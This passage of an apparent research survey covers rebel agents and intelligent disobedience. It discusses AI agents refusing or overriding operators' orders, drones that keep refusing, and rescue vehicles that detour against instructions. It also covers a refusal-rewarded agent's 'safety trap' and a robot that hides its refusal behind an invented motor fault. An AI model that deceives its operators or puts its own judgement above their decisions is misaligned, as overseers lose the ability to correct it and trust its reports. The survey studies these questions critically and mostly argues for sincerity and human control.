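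*Social justice* is a harder case. Aha and Coman accepted that an AI agent protesting on behalf of an oppressed group of AI agents "can be problematic", and suggested that it might instead support a human group, possibly a minority whose rights are at stake. For example, an agent observing a hiring committee might usefully point out that the committee has asked only the women about childcare, which the members may not have noticed. But if they have noticed and see nothing wrong with it, the dispute is about values, and the agent's better information no longer settles it.

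A built-in moral theory wouldn't settle every such dispute either, because moral theories conflict. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) considers a rescue robot that finds other victims on its way to the one it was ordered to save. A utilitarian agent judges actions by their outcomes and a deontological agent follows moral rules whatever the outcome, so they may disagree about when to abandon the assigned task. Someone also has to choose which theory the agent uses, and the operator may not share that theory.

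A rebel agent's justification may also be deceptive, which is a separate problem. Coman and Aha define *counternarrative intelligence* as an agent's ability to produce and use alternative narratives that support, express or justify its rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". In the warehouse, the person's account is that the way is clear. The robot's sincere counternarrative is that a pallet is blocking it. A deceptive robot might stop and blame a motor fault.

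The argument calls for the sincere version, because it gives the operator the missing information. An operator who is deceived into believing in the motor fault can't judge whether the refusal was justified. Deception also conflicts with Aha's demand that agents explain themselves so that people can calibrate their trust. One could defend it in extreme cases, such as misleading an attacker who orders a robot to help hurt somebody. But the robot would first have to identify the attacker correctly, and it could deceive an honest operator just as well.

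### Does the agent have to understand the order?

Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, object to the vocabulary. They distinguish behaviour that merely fails to conform from true disobedience, which requires some understanding of the instruction. If the warehouse robot stops because a sensor cuts the power whenever something comes too close, it has not disobeyed, because it would have stopped whether or not it had received an order.

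They accept refusal in principle. Briggs co-authored *Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion*, and Scheutz, in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, wrote that robots "must be able to disobey in order to obey". Their criticism does suggest that the rebel-agent idea is too broad. Mirsky and Stone read Coman and Aha's category as including even unintentional disobedience, where a robot has misunderstood a command, and calling that rebellion makes a mistake sound deliberate.

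Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) offers a partial answer. Even if developers built the refusal in, the agent is still disobeying its user, whatever the mechanism. This matters in practice because the user has to deal with a machine that won't do as they ask. But it doesn't answer the point about understanding, which the argument for justified refusal needs. To tell that an order would defeat the operator's aim, an agent has to represent both the order and the aim. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) accepts this condition, starting from the view that an agent must be able to understand and obey directives before it can selectively override them.

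### When disobedience backfires

An agent can understand an order and still misjudge what the person wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed this risk mathematically. In their model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to comply. Each action has several features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The human knows the weights, but sometimes gives a poor order by mistake. The robot doesn't know the weights and has to infer them from the orders. The *autonomy advantage* is the average value that the robot gains by using its own judgement:

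Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of the weights never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the human always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best.

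An invented example shows both the gain and the danger. Suppose the warehouse robot can carry the package at three speeds. The person likes speed but dislikes jolting, so the value of each option is twice its speed minus its jolting. The last column follows the paper's formula for human error, in which the person is more likely to order better options but still makes mistakes. The probability of an order is proportional to e raised to its value, with the error parameter set to 1.

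| Option | Speed | Jolting | Value | How often the person orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 | 2 | 21% |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 3 | 58% |
| Fast | 3 | 4 | 2 | 21% |

An obedient robot earns 2.58 on average. A robot that has learned the weights always chooses medium and earns 3, so its autonomy advantage is 0.42.

Now suppose that the designers left jolting out of the robot's model, so the robot considers only speed. It goes fast if it concludes that the person likes speed, and slowly if it concludes that the person dislikes it. It never chooses medium, however often the person orders it to. It earns 2, and its autonomy advantage is −0.58. Milli and colleagues call this kind of loss "rebellion regret".

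They found that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. A robot with extra features still did better than one that always obeyed. So they recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few, and erring on the side of obedience. One of their methods picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable, and a robot that uses it should nearly always obey the first order. They propose that if the robot would disobey that order, it should defer to the human, because its model is probably missing something.

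This is a serious objection to overriding, because a robot with a bad model can be confident and wrong. Mirsky illustrates the same danger with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The objection is weaker against rebel agents as a whole, because the robot in the model can only obey or disobey and can't speak. A robot that asked "why medium?" could find out about the jolting. The robot in the model also has no private knowledge of the world, such as a view of the pallet, so the model leaves out the situation on which Aha and Coman's argument mainly rests.

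### Intelligent disobedience

Intelligent disobedience is a narrower idea than rebellion, and guide dogs are its standard example. A guide dog refuses to step into a busy crossing when its owner tells it to go, but it still means to get the owner across and moves once the road is safe. Mirsky and Stone treat intelligent disobedience as a kind of rebellion in which the robot is altruistic and proactive, and its designers deliberately gave it the ability to disobey. They use "proactive" more loosely than Aha and Coman, in whose framework a dog that refuses the command "go" would be reactive.

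Mirsky and Stone divide the process into five steps. The warehouse robot would identify the *global objectives*, such as keeping people safe, and the *local objective* of delivering this package. Through *plan recognition*, it would work out that the person is about to step backwards. A *consistency check* would show that this movement conflicts with the objectives, and *mediation* would be the stop and the warning. These steps cover what an agent must work out before it disobeys in more detail than Coman and Aha's stages do. They give less detail about what happens afterwards, which Coman and Aha treat as a separate stage.

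The larger difference is in the motives. A rebel agent may act for itself, for an unrelated purpose such as collecting research data, or even against its handler. Mirsky and Stone count disobedience as intelligent only when its motive is assistive. This excludes most of the cases that the argument for objecting doesn't support, including refusal purely for self-actualization.

Some self-interested motives can still justify disobedience. Mirsky and Stone note that a robot's own motives can partly overlap with its handler's, as when a guide robot takes a detour to refuel so it can work longer. Almost anything that keeps a robot running eventually helps its handler, so this reasoning could excuse many detours. But a handler who is late for a train would probably want the robot to ask before taking one.

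## Testing and explaining refusals, and the RaD-AI workshops

Boggs and colleagues simulated a case in which obeying and refusing both do harm. That choice is harder than a robot's decision to stop before a person trips over a pallet, where refusing does little harm.

### Drones that object to spraying

An operator on the ground knows where the plants of a harmful invasive species grow and wants all of them gone. The operator orders drones to spray herbicide, which kills every plant within one square of the drone. Endangered plants grow in the same area, and the designers programmed the drones to protect them. A drone handles each order as follows:

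1. It checks whether an endangered plant is within range of the spray. If not, it sprays.
2. If there is one, the drone objects, reports which plants are at risk and suggests other goals if it can find any.
3. The operator accepts the objection or insists on the order.
4. If the operator insists, the drone either gives in or drops the goal anyway.

The operator was also a program, so no people took part. A weighted random draw decided steps 3 and 4. Boggs and colleagues call the operator's chance of insisting its *resolve*. They call the drone's chance of giving in its *rebelliousness*, which is misleading because a drone with a rebelliousness of 1 always obeys in the end. *Persistence*, the chance that the drone holds out, is a clearer measure.

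The simulated world was a 10 by 10 grid with five drones and one operator. Plants covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the squares, and the ratio of endangered to invasive plants was 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Resolve and rebelliousness each took five values from 0 to 1. Boggs and colleagues ran each of the 225 combinations three times.

As the operator's resolve rose from 0 to 1, the share of invasive plants destroyed rose by about 60 percentage points, and the share of endangered plants that survived fell by about as much. The drones' persistence changed each share by only about 20 points. Boggs and colleagues explain this gap by noting that persistence matters only if the operator insists. That can't be the whole explanation, because resolve also matters only if the drone might give in. In a single exchange, the chance that a drone sprays despite its objection is the chance that the operator insists times the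 chance that the drone gives in, so the two should have equal effects. The difference may come from repeated orders, since an operator may retry a goal that a drone refused but never gives a drone the same goal again after accepting its objection.

### Whose priorities count?

Boggs and colleagues combined the two shares into a score to judge whether persistence was good. They used three weightings: "careless" (invasive plants count double), "even" and "cautious" (endangered plants count double).

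Suppose that the grid holds ten plants of each kind, so that each plant is 10% of its kind. At spot A, the spray would kill one invasive and one endangered plant. At spot B, it would kill two invasive plants and one endangered one. Spraying changes the score by these amounts:

| Weighting (invasive : endangered) | Spot A | Spot B |
|---|---|---|
| Careless (2:1) | 2×10 − 1×10 = +10 | 2×20 − 1×10 = +30 |
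| Even (1:1) | 1×10 − 1×10 = 0 | 1×20 − 1×10 = +10 |
| Cautious (1:2) | 1×10 − 2×10 = −10 | 1×20 − 2×10 = 0 |

At spot A, the same refusal gains 10 points, loses 10 or makes no difference, depending on whose priorities the score reflects. In the experiment, persistent drones likewise scored better under the cautious weighting and worse under the careless one, while their persistence made no difference under the even weighting.

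The design has a weakness at spot B, where refusing never gains anything. The drone objects there just as it does at spot A, because it objects whenever an endangered plant is in range. Boggs and colleagues describe their approach as weighing costs and benefits, but the drones don't weigh anything. The experiment therefore measures the effect of stubbornness and provides little evidence of how well a drone with good judgement would do. Boggs and colleagues do conclude that a drone would need to estimate both the operator's resolve and the mission's priorities before choosing how far to rebel.

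### What the final say does to oversight

Boggs and colleagues give the drone the final say because it is the one in the field. But once the drone has objected, the operator knows what the drone knows. Any remaining dispute is about how much an endangered plant is worth, which the drone's view from the air doesn't help settle. A fully persistent drone makes these decisions instead of the operator. A moderately persistent drone is arguably worse to work with, since the operator can't predict whether it will obey an order.

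A better defence of the drone is that, as Boggs and colleagues mention, a mission's priorities may come from people who supervise both the operator and the drones. If a conservation agency has banned spraying near endangered plants, a drone that keeps refusing to spray there is obeying the agency. But then the agency should make the final decision, so the drone should pause and refer the dispute to it rather than refuse permanently. Waiting for an answer usually does little harm, because the operator can still spray the weed tomorrow, whereas killing an endangered plant is irreversible.

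### What a refusing agent should tell its operator

Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that an agent that can refuse should be able to explain itself, because it is harder to predict. Operators who know that an agent may rebel are also more likely to suspect rebellion whenever it does something odd. Dannenhauer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that has a remote operator.

In one version, the drone flies around a lake instead of straight across. Its goal hasn't changed, but its planner treats flying over water as dangerous, and the operator doesn't know that. In another, the operator does know, but is surprised when the drone leaves its usual route and later flies home over the lake. A fire had blocked the way, and the detour had used so much fuel that the drone could only get home across the water. An operator who can't see the fire might think the drone had made an extra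 delivery. In a third, the drone comes across a car crash, airlifts the driver to hospital and no longer has the fuel to deliver the package.

In the three cases, the operator doesn't know about a preference, an event and a new goal, respectively. A good explanation therefore has to make clear whether the agent changed its goal or only its route, and why it didn't do what the operator expected. In one sample answer, the operator asks whether the route around the lake was the most efficient, and the drone replies that it was, given its preferences. That is true, but it doesn't help an operator who doesn't know about those preferences.

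Dannenhauer and colleagues propose explanations in layers. If the operator asks why the agent abandoned a goal, the agent first replies that it met a discrepancy it couldn't resolve. If the operator asks a follow-up question, the agent says which action had become impossible and which part of the goal depended on it. To answer, the agent needs a record of its decisions. After thousands of actions and several changes of goal, a full record may take too much storage, but working out the reasons afterwards takes time. Dannenhauer and colleagues do not resolve this trade-off, and they had not built an agent that explains itself this way.

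An agent that rejects a goal outright must also show that it found no acceptable way to achieve it. It usually can't prove that no such way exists, so Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that the operator and the agent look for one together, with the operator proposing changes to the plan and the agent checking them. This would suit the spraying drones well. If an endangered plant stands to the right of the target, the operator could suggest spraying from the left, where only the target is within range. If the user still wants to override the refusal, Slavkovik and colleagues would also require them to show that they have the authority.

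### The RaD-AI workshops

Much of the later work on refusals comes from the Rebellion and Disobedience in AI (RaD-AI) workshops. Aha, Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone organised the first, held online in May 2022 as part of AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. In the RaD-AI call for papers, the organisers challenged the assumption that a good agent is one that complies, and asked, "When and how should an artificial agent rebel or otherwise disobey?"

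The workshop has met every year since, and not all of its speakers have favoured rebellion. The 2023 programme followed the five steps of intelligent disobedience that Mirsky and Stone had proposed. In a talk that year, Matthias Scheutz argued that nobody needs or wants rebel robots. He prefers robots that understand people's norms well enough to tell when they should reject an instruction. Such a robot might refuse the same orders as one of Aha's rebel agents, so the dispute is partly about the word "rebel". The 2024 workshop, in New Zealand, included research on trust in disobedient robots and on how politely a robot should refuse. It ended with a panel on whether disobedience is acceptable when it is for the user's own good.

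The fourth RaD-AI workshop, which Aha opened as co-chair in Detroit in May 2025, included a session on language models. According to the RaD-AI (2025) programme, Ruchen Wen, Francis Ferraro and Cynthia Matuszek presented work on GPT-4 as a moral reasoner for robots that reject commands. A second talk covered language models that act on users' behalf and disobey them to serve the users' unstated objectives.

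The fifth workshop took place in Paphos, Cyprus, on 26 May 2026. Aha was again on the organising committee, with Mirsky, Gordon Briggs, Peta Masters, Sarath Sreedharan, Mor Vered and Wen. In her call, Mirsky gave the training of language models to avoid harmful output as an example of appropriate non-compliance, and asked what separates true disobedience from behaviour that only looks like it. In *Second Call for Papers and Extended Deadline*, Mirsky (2026) announced invited speakers whose fields include computational law, planning and deception. None of the main papers mention language models in their titles, and most deal with planning, games, law and ethics.

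Aha presented two methods at these workshops with Héctor Muñoz-Avila and Paola Rizzo: R-HTN in 2025 and *Moral Rebel Agents* in 2026.

### Abandoning a task or replanning it

R-HTN is a hierarchical task network planner that checks built-in directives while it carries out a plan. A directive is a test that any state of the world either passes or fails, such as "no drone is in a red zone". The algorithm works through a list of tasks:

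1. It breaks the first task down until it reaches a single action.
2. It checks whether the current state violates a directive.
3. If not, it predicts the state after the action and checks that as well.
4. If it finds a violation, it calls a repair procedure, which changes the task list.
5. Otherwise it carries out the action, observes the result and moves on to the next task.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. A *Compliant* agent ignores the directives. A *Nonadaptive* agent stops when it would violate one and waits for a new command. An *Adaptive* agent looks for another way to do the task. For example, if the next step down leads into a red zone, it takes the safe move that leaves it closest to its destination.

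In the main test, a simulated user sent five drones to different destinations on a 20 by 20 grid with ten red zones. The zones jumped to new places at random, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 50% per time step. The figures are averages over 100 runs for each probability.

| Agent | Destinations reached (out of 5) | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2–3 | 4–6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2–2.5 | 0 |
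| Adaptive | 4–4.5 | 0 |

Replanning clearly beat giving up and also beat obedience, but the simulation's energy settings make obedience look especially bad. Each drone started with 38 energy points. A normal step used 1 point, while a step into, within or out of a red zone used 20. Entering and leaving a zone therefore took 40 points, more than a drone ever had, so an obedient drone that entered one would rarely get much further. If crossing a red zone had taken only a little extra energy, the direct route might have won.

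The absence of violations is also less impressive than it sounds, because the agents checked every move in advance, their predictions were accurate, and red zones never appeared where an agent already was. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave uncertain outcomes, such as a gust of wind that blows a drone sideways, to future work. When an action would violate several directives at once, R-HTN arbitrarily picks one to respond to.

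They ran the same comparison in a game where a character collects gold and monsters replace the red zones. The Adaptive character was a coward that walked around monsters. It never died and collected the most gold, while the Compliant one died in more than half the runs. If a monster was standing on the gold, the coward abandoned the task.

That is a full refusal. A detour around a red zone is a much milder form of disobedience, since the user still gets what they asked for. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that designers could build "avoid red zones" into an ordinary planner as a safety constraint. They see a clearer case of rebellion in a drone that works out that it has to enter a red zone to avoid a crash.

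### Rescuing the wrong person

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, a user orders a rescue vehicle to save one particular victim, John. The vehicle can carry two people, and on the way it may come within reach of another victim, Sheila. Before each move, a vehicle that is allowed to make detours decides whether to fetch her first:

1. It checks that it has room and that Sheila is within five squares.
2. It predicts the state in which it has picked her up.
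3. It scores that state, with 100 points for each person rescued, 50 for each person on board and −100 for each death, minus the time taken and any exposure to hazards.
4. If the score is higher than at present, and the detour passes any further tests, it fetches her and replans the rest of the trip.

If Sheila is four squares away over safe ground, fetching her scores 50 − 4 = +46, so a utilitarian vehicle goes to get her. But this calculation ends with the pickup, so if the detour makes the vehicle too late for John, his death isn't counted. The utilitarian vehicle's poor record with assigned victims is therefore evidence against a short-sighted rule, not against utilitarianism itself.

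Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo ran five types of vehicle through 1,000 random scenarios. Each had five victims, with 45 time units to reach them, and five hazard zones that a vehicle could cross only by breaking a norm. In one version, hazards didn't slow the vehicle down:

| Vehicle | Rule | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Follow the order | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also fetch others if the score rises | 63.3% |
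| Deontic | Follow the order, but avoid hazards | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Fetch others, but avoid hazards | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | The same, but only if the assigned victim can still be saved | 81.1% |

The last two vehicles both avoid hazards and fetch other people, but the dutiful one first checks that it can still reach John in time. That check raised the share of assigned victims rescued by 30 percentage points. The dutiful vehicle also saved more people overall, 1.54 per mission against 1.36.

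In the other version, a step into a hazard took six time units instead of one. The amoral vehicle's rate fell to 72.6%, below the dutiful vehicle's 81.2%. Running both versions was a good idea, because it separates the effect of breaking a norm from the effect of losing time, which the red-zone test doesn't do.

It also shows a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. When hazards took no extra time, the obedient vehicle saved every assigned victim, while the deontic and dutiful ones lost about 19%. Allowing for overlaps, the hazard zones cover roughly that share of the grid, so the lost victims were probably the ones inside the zones, where these vehicles wouldn't go. Whether that refusal is justified depends on the norm's purpose. It may be justified if driving in would endanger the people on board. But the user should be able to overrule it if the only risk is minor damage to the vehicle,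 and the simulated user can't.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, by Benedikt Hornig and Mirsky, models a similar problem mathematically. A leader proposes actions, and a follower with better information about danger obeys or disobeys. The follower earns a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one. In a "safety trap", the leader can no longer reach the goal, but the follower can keep earning points by blocking harmful proposals. An agent rewarded for refusing may therefore come to prefer situations where there is always something to refuse. Hornig and Mirsky show that optimal play still reaches the goal if a safe path exists, but they assume a world that doesn't change and a follower that recognises every danger.

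The more autonomy an agent has, the more its disobedience can affect. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky sets out a scale from level 0, where an agent can't deliberately disobey, to level 5, where it could reject its whole mission. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. Mirsky wrote in 2025 that disobedience at level 4 or above was uncommon, and argued that human designers should keep ultimate control.

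### Language models

Developers already train language models to refuse some requests, and it matters a great deal whether a model refuses openly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models that use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation but stay faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should respect firm safety boundaries and be truthful about what they do. A model that follows this guidance can decline a harmful request, but it shouldn't pretend to comply. It is hard to recognise which requests to decline, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. A model can also go against its operators' wishes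 without refusing anything. Suppose that testers tell a model to break into a simulated company, but a configuration mistake has connected it to a real one. If the model notices signs that the target is real and continues, it follows its instructions exactly but does something its operators don't want. They would be glad if it disobeyed by stopping and reporting that the target looks real.
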